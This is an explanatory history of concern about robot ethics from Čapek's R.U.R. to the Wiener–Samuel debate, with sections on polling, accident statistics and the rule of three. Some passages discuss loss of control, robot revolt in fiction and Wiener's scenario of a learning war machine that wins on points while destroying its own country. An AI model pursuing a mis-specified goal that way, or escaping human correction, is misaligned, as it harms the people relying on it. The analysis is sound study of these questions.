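# Concern about robot ethics since 1920, and the evidence that deployed systems are under control

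## What counts as concern, and what counts as evidence of control

Robot ethics is the study of the moral questions raised by designing, using and living with robots, such as who is responsible for the harm a machine does, which jobs and decisions people should hand over to one, and whether a robot could deserve moral consideration. The word "robot" first appeared in 1920, in a Czech play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* dates the first publications on the ethics of robots to the early 2000s, so the concern is much older than the field. Concern has risen and fallen several times since 1920, among both the general public and engineers, and in each period a manufacturer, an army, a regulator or someone else has replied that the machines then in use were under control. Both the concern and the assurances are hard to check because the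 terms are ambiguous. "Concern" can mean an answer to a pollster, a run of newspaper stories or a conference of concerned professors, and "under control" has at least four meanings.

### Robots, robot ethics and machine ethics

A robot is a machine that senses and acts in the physical world with some independence. The official engineering definition, in the international standards body ISO's glossary *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), is similar. It requires a programmed mechanism that moves itself or other things with "a degree of autonomy", meaning the ability to perform intended tasks based on sensing and current state, without human intervention. A manipulator that a person steers from a distance therefore doesn't qualify. ISO calls it a "robotic device", though hospitals and newspapers often call such machines robots. The ordinary factory arm barely qualifies, since it follows a fully defined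 script with very little sensing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Driverless cars are also robots, while human-shaped machines make up a very small part of the total.

Artificial intelligence (AI), by contrast, is software. Some robots use it and some do not, and a chatbot has no body. Two newer terms also refer to software. General-purpose AI means a model that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and an agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step. People have never kept their worries about robots and software separate. Older writers applied "robot" to missiles, automatic factories and computers, and today's pollsters mostly ask about AI, so a history of concern about robots has to cover many things that are not robots.

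The engineer Gianmarco Veruggio coined the word "roboethics", according to Capurro (2011) in *The Quest for Roboethics*. It covers three subjects, according to Asaro (2006) in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*: the ethical systems that engineers build into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use robots, and the ethics of how people treat robots. Work on the first is called machine ethics. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, distinguished it from computer ethics, which had mostly dealt with how humans use machines. Machine ethics aims to make the machine's own behaviour towards people, and perhaps towards other machines, ethically acceptable.

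Capurro notes that the debate sometimes blurs or leaves implicit the difference between thinking ethically about robots and trying to make robots think ethically. The difference matters for control because a machine can be safe without moral reasoning, and even elaborate moral rules don't make a robot with a faulty brake safe. Asaro calls an automated driving system "morally simplistic" because nobody should get hurt if its designers did their work well and it performs as designed.

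### Measuring concern

Public concern is worry among the general population, and professional concern is worry among the people who build or study the systems. One can rise or fall without the other, and neither alone shows whether the worry was justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "concerns" as a typical response to any new technology. Some of its examples turned out to be quaint, such as the worry that trains would be too fast for souls, while others were right and important, such as the worry that cars would change towns.

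Polls measure public concern most directly, but their results depend on the question. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent American surveys on AI. The Pew Research Center asked whether people were more concerned or more excited and offered a middle answer; 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good; 55% chose harm and 34% chose good. The positive share was nearly four times as high in the Quinnipiac poll, although the negative shares were almost the same.

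Changes in wording also make it harder to compare answers over time. In 2021 Pew put a short definition before its question and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". The wording was different by 2026, but Pew reports the answers as one trend. Results also depend on who answers. Roser left out every poll that lets anyone sign up, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel.

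Pollsters also often ask people to name the most important problem facing the country, a question with a different flaw. Mueller (1996), writing about foreign affairs, described it as something of a contest in which respondents pick one irritant from all those in the news. When a war begins, fewer people can name machines as the top problem even if nobody has become less worried about them.

Representative polling began only in the 1930s, and for long stretches after that pollsters didn't ask about robots. Press counts reach further back. A researcher chooses a newspaper, counts the articles that mention robots or AI, and perhaps sorts them by tone, as Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz did for *New York Times* coverage of AI from 1986 on. Such a count mainly measures what editors chose to print, and other people work hard to influence that choice. Nisbet (2006), in a study of why plant biotechnology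 caused so little controversy in the United States compared with the rest of the world, opens with an environmental campaigner who thought a major media controversy might take power away from the industry. A jump in coverage may therefore reflect either growing anxiety among readers or a successful campaign.

The usual evidence of professional concern is activity: papers, conferences, codes of conduct, open letters and surveys of researchers. These measures can make a small group look large. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, AI researchers had all but given up the aim of general intelligence after the setbacks of the late twentieth century, but a small group kept pursuing it and has run a niche conference series on it since 2008. A count of conferences would include that group and miss everyone else, because people don't hold meetings about questions they think are idle.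 Raw totals also mislead. More has probably appeared on the ethics of AI and robotics since early 2020 than in all the years before, according to the same encyclopedia, but part of that growth must come from there being more researchers, who publish more about everything. Writers on the ethics of a technology also tend to discuss its problems and leave its merits to others, so a large number of ethics papers is weak evidence of alarm.

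### What might drive the swings

The main candidates for what pushes concern up and down are the economy, fiction and the press, technical demonstrations, accidents, and organised advocates. Each would produce a somewhat different pattern. If the economy were the main driver, fear that machines will take jobs should follow unemployment more closely than it follows the number of machines installed. If demonstrations drove concern, it should jump after a striking public display, even where the systems in daily use had not changed. If accidents drove it, it should rise after deaths and injuries, mostly those that people heard about. If fiction and the press drove it, its changes should match the timing of films and headlines, and if advocates did, the timing of campaigns.

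In practice the traces overlap. Most people learn of an accident from the press, and advocates choose when to publicise one. Concern has also swung sharply only a handful of times since 1920, too few for timing alone to separate five causes. Telling them apart therefore depends largely on evidence about mechanism (who wrote the story, what the respondents had seen, which events the campaigners cited).

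Concern may also fall even if the problem has not improved. In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. First, a problem alarms some experts while the public ignores it. Second, a dramatic event alarms the public, who are very confident that society can fix the problem quickly. Third, people gradually realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Fourth, they grow discouraged or bored, and their attention moves to another issue. Fifth, the problem attracts only occasional interest, while the agencies and programmes set up during the alarm continue. On this account, public attention is a poor guide to conditions, which are usually far worse before the public notices than afterwards.

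*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's idea on the American federal government by coding 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of government bodies between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where the data allowed a comparison, activity averaged 66% more after the peak than before it, so it did not fall back to its earlier level. This supports Downs's view of what survives a wave of attention, though changes to government bodies are an indirect sign of public feeling.

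It is less clear how well the cycle fits robots. Downs limited it to problems that hurt a minority, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. Injuries to factory workers match that description, but a robot uprising does not, because nobody has suffered one and the idea has always been exciting.

### Four senses of "under control"

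A control claim is a statement that a deployed system (one in real use, rather than a prototype or a forecast) is under control. "Under control" may mean that the system follows its specification, that people can stop it in time, that it rarely does harm, or that outsiders can check it, and each meaning requires different evidence.

Testing provides the evidence that a robot meets its specification. Engineers distinguish verification, which confirms that a product meets its stated requirements, from validation, which confirms that it meets the requirements of a particular intended use. ISO applies both terms to robotics. A robot can pass verification and fail validation if the people who wrote its requirements forgot something.

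A stop button protects people only if someone presses it in time. ISO defines the operator as the person designated to start, monitor and stop the machine, so the button is no protection if the operator is not monitoring or if the harm happens before the operator can reach it. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system at all, and most accidents with machines fall well short of that.

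Rarity of harm is measured by rates. Outside checking requires that someone without a stake in the answer can examine the machine and its records and publish what they find.

A robot vacuum cleaner can meet its specification and still cause harm. Suppose the specification requires it to cover the floor, keep off the stairs and return to its charger, and it does so every day. One morning it sucks up an earring. The specification includes nothing about earrings, so the machine has still met it. Asaro mentions this kind of mishap, along with lost scraps of writing, terrified cats and people who trip, and points out that preventing these fairly minor harms would take a great deal of sophisticated design.

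At home, the owner could have stopped the cleaner with one foot, but at the office the owner couldn't stop it and didn't know there was any reason to. The cleaner probably does little damage, but the owner has no figure for how often it does any. A consumer laboratory could provide an outside check by buying the same model and running it over a test floor, but the test would cover only the software installed that day. The manufacturer can be right that the machine is under control even if the owner is also right to want the earring back.

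### Accidents, exposure and the rule of three

Most disputes about control end up at the claim that harm is rare, and the usual evidence for it is a count of accidents. A count alone shows very little because it leaves out how much the systems were used. Suppose a company's robots injure 10 people in one year and 30 the next. Injuries have tripled, but if the robots worked one million hours in the first year and six million in the second, the injury rate has halved, from 10 per million hours to 5. Hours worked are a measure of exposure, the amount of use during which harm could have occurred. For cars the measure would be miles driven, and for software perhaps tasks run.

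Whether 5 injuries per million hours is good depends on the benchmark rate, which is the rate of harm used for comparison. If people doing the same work without robots suffer 4 injuries per million hours, the robots are still worse, even though they have improved. The two rates must also count the same kinds of injury and cover the same work. A benchmark that counts only injuries serious enough to keep someone off work can't be compared with a robot log that includes every bruise. Similarly, if robots do only the easy half of a job, a lower injury rate doesn't show that they are safer than people who do all of it.

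What if there have been no accidents at all? The surgeons Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, faced this question when colleagues reported keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. They took their answer from a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley. Let p be the chance of harm in one trial, where a trial may be an operation, a journey or an hour of work. The chance that one trial passes without harm is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent trials all do so is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely such a clean run becomes. The highest risk still compatible with the record, at the customary 95% level, is the one that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

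(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three". It works well for more than 30 trials and tolerably for fewer. At 20 trials it gives 15%, while the exact answer is 14%.

After 1,000 trials without harm, the upper limit on the risk is 3 in 1,000. After a million, it is 3 in a million. If mass use brings a billion trials a year, a risk of 3 in a million would mean 3,000 harms a year. The rule also shows how long a robot must run without harm to match a benchmark. If people cause one injury in 100,000 hours, a robot needs about 300,000 hours without an injury before its upper limit falls to the same rate.

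Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which had reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limit on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series. They called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend a technique based on one such study.

The limit is an upper bound on risk, though it is easily mistaken for an estimate. A new machine with a short clean record has a high upper bound because little is known about it, but it may be very safe. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism, and that the rule can lead decision makers to mix methods when they compare risks. Comparing the upper bound for a new robot with the best estimate for an old one would bias the comparison against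 the new robot.

The rule assumes that trials are independent, conditions stay the same and every harm is reported. Robot deployments can violate all three assumptions. A thousand robots with the same software share the same faults, and a thousand passes down one empty corridor test little more than a few passes would. A software update, a new site or a less watchful operator can make the earlier record a poor guide to the next trial. If only a fraction r of harms are recorded, the chance of a recorded harm in each trial is rp, and the limit on the true risk rises to 3/(rn). With one harm in ten reported, a million trials with no recorded harm support a limit of 30 in a million, the same limit as a hundred thousand harm-free trials with full reporting.

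## Robots as rebels and as job-takers, 1920 to 1945

Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.* (short for "Rossum's Universal Robots") introduced both the word "robot" and the story of a robot revolt. Čapek's brother Josef suggested the word, from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. The play officially premiered in Prague in January 1921, but amateurs in the town of Hradec Králové had already staged it without permission and were heavily fined, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Karel Čapek’s robots took on a life of their own*.

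### The revolt in R.U.R.

Čapek's Robots are made of synthetic flesh and look like people. A company makes them on a remote island and sells them by the thousand to factories, farms and armies. Its manager, Domin, admits that they put people out of work, but promises that within ten years they will produce so much that nobody will be poor or need to work. He also says that the Robots are intelligent but have no soul and therefore want nothing, which comes close to claiming that they are under control.

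The labour historian Tobias Higbie points out in *Why Do Robots Rebel?* that the cause of the revolt is not very clear. In his account of the plot (Higbie 2012), the first Robots felt no pain and let the factory machinery crush their limbs, so a company scientist gave them pain to make them protect themselves. Some then began to seize up and stop work, and the company scrapped them. Ten years later, governments are using Robot soldiers against people, and the Robots have formed an international organisation. Domin plans to build "National Robots" in each country who will hate those from other factories, but he is too late. The Robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. Their leader, who had worked in the factory library, says he rebelled because he had read human history and learned that people slaughter and dominate.

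Blackbird's *R.U.R. Introduction* (2022) highlights a passage in which Alquist blames the shareholders, telling Domin that they dream of dividends and that the dividends are the ruin of mankind. Čapek cared less about the Robots than his critics did. After Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton joined a public discussion of the play in London, Čapek replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.

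### From workers to machines

*R.U.R.* opened in New York in October 1922 and had more than 180 performances there by the following March. Many reviewers took the Robots to represent industrial workers, and their revolt to represent the Russian Revolution of 1917. John Corbin of the *New York Times* thought the enemy of civilisation was the "mechanized human being" rather than the machine. Robert Allerton Parker, in the *Independent*, saw the Robots as a proletariat whose numbers threatened to swamp civilisation. One newspaper reader blamed reformers for giving factory hands a little dangerous knowledge by building libraries for them.

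Labour writers tended to side with the Robots. Rosa Knuuti, in a magazine of the radical union Industrial Workers of the World, interpreted the "people" whom the Robots kill as the ruling class. The electrical workers' journal wrote approvingly that the Robots had formed a union and taken over the world. *Labor Age* praised the play as a warning to capitalism but found it weak on how workers would rule after winning. These writers disagreed about whether workers should revolt, but none of them worried about machinery getting out of control.

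Higbie argues that by the early 1930s the robot no longer stood for workers who might revolt and was usually a metal machine that took people's jobs. His evidence comes from reviews, cartoons, photographs, advertisements, and the mainstream, labour and radical press. The costumes show the change. The Robots wore plain matching uniforms in the 1922 New York production, riveted helmets by 1929, and metal helmets and shoulder pads in a 1938 BBC television version. A 1927 *Life* cartoon still drew Ford's workers as wind-up dolls having their springs replaced, but in 1933 the *New York Times* remarked that "robot" had once meant men reduced to machines and now meant machines raised almost to the level of humanity.

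Čapek hated the idea that machines could replace people or rebel. In *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (Čapek, 1996), a later translation of his 1935 newspaper column, he refused all responsibility for it.

The direction of the change seems right, but its timing and extent are less certain, because Higbie worked from chosen examples and did not count how often newspapers used the word in each sense. Some examples don't fit his account. In October 1922 the critic Heywood Broun was already telling readers that a Robot is "a mechanical man", and in *In the New York Theaters* (1922) he took the play to be about the relation of man and machinery. The older sense survived at least until 1939, when the *New York Times* wrote that Germany was remaking the Czechs into robots. Higbie says the change happened because labour writers refuted the picture of workers as a mindless mass and because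 business could shape how people imagined industry, but his material can't show which mattered more.

The fear that machines would take jobs predates the Depression. Victor Olander, an official of the Illinois State Federation of Labor, was using the plot of *R.U.R.* in speeches about machines and unemployment in 1927, two years before the crash. The Depression made the fear far more pressing, since nearly a quarter of American workers had no job by 1933. It is less clear how many of them blamed machines. Gizmodo Australia cites the writer Virginia Postrel's figure that about 25% of jobless Americans blamed automation by the end of the Depression, but there is no comparable figure from the 1920s. After the war, the fear returned as concern about "automation".

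### The musicians' robot

The musicians' campaign against recorded sound made the most organised use of the robot as a job-taker. Sound films had made cinema orchestras unnecessary after *The Jazz Singer* (1927). In 1929 the American Federation of Musicians placed an advertisement in some 600 newspapers, showing a robot tearing at a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled. *Time* reported that the union's president, Joseph Weber, put the number of jobless musicians at 10,000. In 1930 the union set up a Music Defense League and asked readers to enrol by post.

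By March the union was advertising that 1,785,229 people had joined in sixty days. This was its own count, and signing a form took little effort. The union spent over $500,000 on the campaign, but the cinemas kept using recordings. Black Gate's *A Robot Has No Soul* (2018) suggests that the public liked to support underdogs as long as doing so didn't affect them. It puts the job losses at 5,000 and calculates that giving $100 to each musician who lost a job would probably have achieved more.

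The "robot" here was a soundtrack, so no actual robot had taken anyone's job. Weber said he had no objection to scientific progress, or even to mechanical music, except where it served profit at the expense of art. A trade union paid for many of the robots that appeared in newspapers in 1930, so they are better evidence of what musicians feared than of what readers feared.

### The robot that shot its inventor

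In September 1932 American newspapers reported that a robot had shot its master. The robot was Alpha, a large metal figure that the British inventor Harry May exhibited as a machine that obeyed spoken commands. Gizmodo's *Alpha the Robot Shoots His Inventor (1932)* retells the most dramatic version, in which May put a pistol in Alpha's hand and crossed the room to set up a target. Alpha rose without an order, stepped forward, ignored May's shouts to stop and fired, shattering the bones of May's hand. May supposedly said he had always felt Alpha would turn on him some day.

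A less dramatic account is much more likely. *Shot by Robot* (1932), a short item in New Zealand's King Country Chronicle, reports that May was loading a blank cartridge in front of a crowd at an exhibition in Brighton when the gun went off and burned his hand. At that moment, as part of the act, Alpha's voice was warning him that it would blow his hand off. May could only suggest that something said in the audience had affected the mechanism. He said he would carry on with the shows because otherwise it would look as if Alpha had become his master.

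The dramatic version spread further. Gizmodo's writer found it in newspapers across the United States, but found the milder version in only one American paper, which still used the headline "Maker Is Shot by Robot He Invented". An editorial in the *Ruston Daily Leader* of Louisiana, reprinted in Gizmodo's *Our Dread of Robots (1932)*, called the runaway mechanical man the modern ghost story and said that life had imitated art. The editorial attributed the dread to machinery, which had changed the daily life of everyone from the farmer to the schoolmaster.

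A day later an Ohio paper printed an editorial by Bruce Catton. The passage quoted in Slate's *A Robot Has Shot Its Master* (2011) matches the Louisiana text almost word for word, so the two editorials are probably one syndicated article expressing only Catton's opinion. Slate and Gizmodo both attribute the story's success to the Depression, which is plausible, but the editorial never mentions unemployment. It is about the strangeness of living among machines and *Frankenstein*.

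When May showed Alpha at Macy's department store in New York in 1934, he said that the robot was now foolproof, though it had once fired without warning and taken the skin off his arm from wrist to elbow. He told Time's *Science* that it had also lowered its arm unexpectedly and bruised an assistant so badly that he went to hospital. The second accident got none of the attention of the first, although a heavy arm falling on a bystander is a more ordinary danger than a robot attacking someone deliberately. The number of shows is unknown, so the two injuries cannot be used to calculate an accident rate, and the only evidence that Alpha was foolproof was May's word.

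Alpha probably did not respond to speech. May said that it recognised patterns of pitch in set phrases, which switched on a motor or a recorded answer. *Time* reported that he removed the breastplate to rule out trickery, but the controls were in cabinets behind a curtain, and audience members who tried a command sometimes got no response until May repeated it. *Alpha* (2013), a page on a website about the history of robots, concludes that a hidden assistant almost certainly worked the switches, since Alpha answered ordinary speech in a newsreel more smoothly than the electronics of the time would have allowed. Alpha's feet were also bolted to the platform at Macy's, which casts doubt on the story that it advanced on its maker.

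### Westinghouse's obedient machines

The American electrical company Westinghouse showed the public a more obedient robot. It began as Televox, a device that let a dispatcher operate a distant electrical substation by telephone. The dispatcher's unit sent coded tones down the line, and a unit at the substation lifted the receiver, decoded the tones and opened or closed a switch. Its designer, Roy Wensley, knew that a box of relays would bore the public, so in February 1928 he presented it in New York with a wallboard head, arms and legs, and had it unveil a portrait of George Washington. Reporters wrote that it could run a whole house, and Wensley worked hard to correct them, according to Marsh, in *Elektro the Moto-Man Had the Biggest Brain at the 1939 World’s Fair*.

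Westinghouse built six such figures between 1927 and 1939. In *The American Robot*, the historian Dustin Abnet (2020) argues that the company was troubled by growing scepticism about the machine age and designed them to tame the image of the rampaging robot and reassure people that humans were in charge. He finds this message clearest in Rastus, which Westinghouse showed from 1930. Rastus was a rubber caricature of a Black servant in overalls, named after a minstrel character. At one demonstration, an engineer used a bow to aim a beam of light at Rastus, an apple fell from its head, and it bent forward at the press of a button. The next day's *Chicago Daily Tribune* described electrons as "new slaves", all alike and always dependable, and compared them with workers.

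Abnet adds that audiences didn't necessarily accept the message. Some clearly saw through it. *Labor Age* had joked in 1927 that workers like Televox would be so docile that employers could do without company unions and labour spies.

Elektro, the star of the series, walked, talked and smoked at the New York World's Fair of 1939. It walked by rolling on wheels along a track in the stage. It responded to the rhythm of the operator's speech, so any words with the right rhythm would have worked, but the operators kept to a fixed script. Most commands were three groups of syllables in the pattern three, one, two, with pauses between them, such as "Will you come / down / front please?" The circuit turned each group into an electrical pulse, which opened a shutter in front of a lamp. A light-sensitive tube offstage detected the flash and advanced the relays that started the next trick.

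Marsh reasonably objects to calling Elektro merely a publicity stunt, since its engineers were pioneers of voice control. But the show provided no evidence that a machine working without an operator would stay under control, because Elektro made no choices and so could not disobey.

### Asimov's laws

Isaac Asimov, an American science-fiction writer, was tired of stories in which robots destroy their makers. He had admired Eando Binder's 1939 story about a well-meaning robot whom people wrongly blame for his creator's death. In Asimov's own stories, engineers build safety into every robot's brain. He first set out all three of his Laws of Robotics in "Runaround" (1942). Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm. The Second requires it to obey people unless an order conflicts with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself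 unless that conflicts with either of the others.

In *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over*, an extract published by Literary Hub, the literary scholar Roslynn Haynes describes the laws as a system of ethics designed to prevent the kind of takeover that Čapek had depicted. Within the fiction, the laws are supposed to keep robots under control without anyone watching them or standing ready to switch them off, because a robot cannot knowingly do wrong. Researchers later used the laws as a starting point for real machines, but in 1942 nobody could have built a device that recognised a human being, let alone harm to one.

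"Runaround" is about how the laws fail. Two men on Mercury need selenium to repair the equipment that protects their station from the sun, and they send a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool. He doesn't come back. They find him circling the pool and talking nonsense, and work out the cause:

1. The man who sent Speedy gave the order casually, so the Second Law pushes him forward only weakly.
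2. Speedy was expensive, and his makers had strengthened his Third Law to protect him.
3. There is a danger near the pool that could destroy him, and the Third Law pushes him back harder the closer he gets.

Asimov gives no formula, but the trap is easy to write down. Let O be the strength of the order, which stays the same everywhere, and D(r) the strength of self-protection at distance r from the pool, which grows as r shrinks. Speedy advances while O is greater than D(r) and retreats while it is smaller, so he gets stuck at the distance where

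O = D(r)

The men first try to drive him home by throwing down chemicals that release a gas harmful to him. This raises D, but he only backs away to a new distance where the two sides balance again. Then one of the men walks out into heat that will soon kill him. The First Law outranks the other two, so Speedy breaks off and carries him to safety. The men then send Speedy to another pool with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and he does.

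Speedy follows his specification throughout, and this nearly kills the two men. Haynes notes that when Asimov's robots go wrong, the cause is almost always a human failure of perception or logic. The careless order fits that pattern, but the strengthened Third Law was the manufacturer's decision. Čapek's company had made a similar decision when it made its Robots feel pain to stop them damaging themselves.

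## Wiener and Samuel on whether machines stay within their makers' intentions, 1948 to 1981

By 1959 a real machine, like Asimov's fictional robot Speedy, could follow its instructions exactly and still surprise the person who wrote them. Arthur Samuel, who worked for IBM, had programmed a computer to play checkers (draughts) and improve with practice, and it had learned to beat him. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took this as a sign that people could lose control of learning machines. Samuel disagreed. They argued about it in the journal *Science* in 1960, and Samuel was still arguing in 1981, after Wiener's death. The same question arises for any robot that learns, although Samuel's computer wasn't a robot and couldn't move the pieces.

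Wiener had written about automatic machines since *Cybernetics* (1948), his book on control and communication in animals and machines. The linguistics blog Language Log quotes his early warning that the new industrial revolution was "a two-edged sword", which could destroy humanity if people used it unintelligently. While that warning was about how people used the technology, his 1960 argument was also about the machines themselves, because some could now learn.

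### Wiener's argument

Wiener first gave the argument as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper cutting about him with the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil", but nothing in his main argument requires a machine to be evil, or to want anything. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, set out to refute a belief that he attributed to the man in the street: that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. People concluded from this that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. He replied in four steps:

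1. Machines can exceed some of their designers' limits. After 10 to 20 hours of play, Wiener reported, learning programs could clearly beat the people who had written them at checkers, using tactics that nobody had foreseen.
2. Within a limited range, machines act much faster than people. A machine can therefore outrun human judgement without being more intelligent than a human.
3. People may be able to understand any machine eventually, but perhaps only long after it has finished its task. Their criticism may then come too late to prevent harm.
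4. If people can't interfere effectively once a machine has started, they need to be sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

The third step depends on information as well as speed. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he gets no feedback from them about his position. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner could be bankrupted by a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner had enough time to switch off the factory but didn't know that he should.

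Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. He thought people might well use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They would have to train the machines on war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars for a machine to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points but destroyed the country. For example, a game that awarded a point for every enemy base destroyed but deducted nothing for cities lost at home would reward such a policy.

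Wiener added a weaker argument about slavery. Masters want slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible, and a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his Roman owner. The comparison assumes what it needs to prove, because a Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone bought him and a checkers program did not.

### Samuel's reply

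Samuel answered in *Science* that September. In passages reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what has been put in. He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or lesser ones derived from them by rules the programmer also supplied. He wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

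This already allows for learning, since a program that changes itself does so by a rule that somebody wrote. Samuel took the point much further in an interview for *Fortune* magazine, reported in *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964). He expected programs that would modify their own rules, modify the way they modified them, and even design more powerful machines. But he thought no machine would do any of this until a person had shown it how, and that person would need to understand intelligence better than the machine did. Losing to the checkers program didn't trouble him, because he thought it won through perfect memory and fast calculation, and a human could have done the same analysis given years. Samuel allowed one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart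 attack on the same night.

The choice between magic and a mechanical human will is less difficult than Samuel supposed. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research, accepted the second option, telling *Fortune* that people are no more and no less determinate than computers. If they were right, Samuel's principle is true of people too and offers little comfort, because a man whose genes and upbringing explain everything he does could still do things that would horrify his parents.

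### How the checkers program learned

Both men appealed to the same program, which Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, had described in 1959. To choose a move, it looked at least a few moves ahead, scored the positions it might reach, and worked backwards on the assumption that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for it. The score was a weighted sum of features of the board:

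score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f is a measurement, such as how many more pieces the program has than its opponent, and each w is the weight given to that measurement. Samuel himself made having more pieces always count as good. He also supplied 38 other features, without specifying how much each mattered or even whether it was good or bad. The program used 16 of them at a time and replaced those that seemed to make little difference.

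Samuel's checkers program learned by comparing its first score for a position with the score it got by looking a few moves ahead. If the second score was higher, the features that had counted in the position's favour had probably carried too little weight, and the program moved towards giving them more. It also played against a second version of itself, whose weights stayed fixed during each game. When the learning version won, the other version copied its weights. Eight to ten hours of play was enough for the program to become a better player than Samuel.

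Samuel could not have written down the final weights in advance, although there were only 16, compared with the billions that today's AI models adjust. During one early series of 28 games, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. Two of them lost first place and later regained it with their signs reversed, so that what had counted as good now counted as bad. In some early trials, the program oscillated like a circuit with too long a delay because Samuel's instructions put the calculations in the wrong order. The computer carried out those instructions without malfunctioning.

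The program was weaker than its reputation suggested. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints an account by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, who traces that reputation to a single win in 1962 against Robert Nealey. IBM called Nealey one of the nation's foremost players, but his tournament results never justified the description. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws, and in 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world championship. Although it had not surpassed good human players, it had surpassed its maker, which is all that Wiener's first step requires.

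Samuel published the 1962 game with his own notes, in which he called the program's 25th move a masterstroke and wrote that a win was now certain. Analysis with Chinook, a much stronger checkers program, later showed that the move was a blunder that would have let Nealey draw. Schaeffer believed that nobody had pointed this out in print before his 1997 book. Samuel had written the program and could study the game for as long as he liked, but he still misjudged the move. This is only one move in a harmless game, but it is an example of the delay that Wiener described.

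### A surprising move, step by step

A smaller, invented program shows how a machine can obey every rule and still surprise its author. It scores positions on three features: pieces (P), mobility, meaning the number of available moves (M), and guards left on the back row (G). Each is the program's total minus its opponent's. The author believes in guarding the back row and begins with

score = 4P + 1M + 3G

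The weight of 4 on pieces is fixed. The program adjusts the other two weights after each game. After a win, it adds 1 to the weight of any feature in which it led halfway through the game, and subtracts 1 where it trailed. After a loss, it does the reverse.

The program plays five practice games. In each it leads in mobility and trails in guards, and it wins four and loses one. The weight on mobility gains 4 and loses 1, so it rises from 1 to 4. The weight on guards falls from 3 to 0. The formula is now

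score = 4P + 4M + 0G

In the next game the program has to choose between capturing a piece and sacrificing one:

| Move | P | M | G | Score before practice | Score after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | +1 | −2 | +1 | 4 − 2 + 3 = 5 | 4 − 8 + 0 = −4 |
| Sacrifice | −1 | +3 | 0 | −4 + 3 + 0 = −1 | −4 + 12 + 0 = 8 |

After practice, the game-playing program gives away a piece where it would once have captured one, although its author's instruction to value pieces hasn't changed.

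Samuel could fairly say that nothing magical has happened, since the author wrote the rule, the rule produced the weights, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Wiener could reply that the author didn't foresee the sacrifice, because it also depended on the results of five games that nobody had yet played. Both would be right, because Samuel's "put in" refers to what caused the move, while Wiener's objection is about whether anyone expected it.

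The new weights may also be bad. If the practice opponents rarely attacked an open back row, the program has learned only that guards are useless against weak players. A war game with an unrealistic enemy would have the same flaw.

Samuel himself wrote that if the fixed instruction were wrong, with the sign on the piece count reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers and with practice could only get better at giving its pieces away. In the invented example, changing 4P to −4P makes the untrained program score the capture at −3 and the sacrifice at 7. Samuel treated the sign as part of the experimenter's definition of the task, which supports his view that a machine's purposes come from people. The reversed sign supports Wiener's fourth step just as well, since no amount of learning would correct the mistake.

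### How much control Samuel's argument establishes

Samuel's argument gives good reason to think that a working computer follows its program. But a program may contain mistakes, so the argument establishes the first sense of control, in which a system follows its specification, only where the program correctly expresses that specification. Samuel's exception for malfunctions covers a broken circuit but not the error that made his own program oscillate, because a person put that error in.

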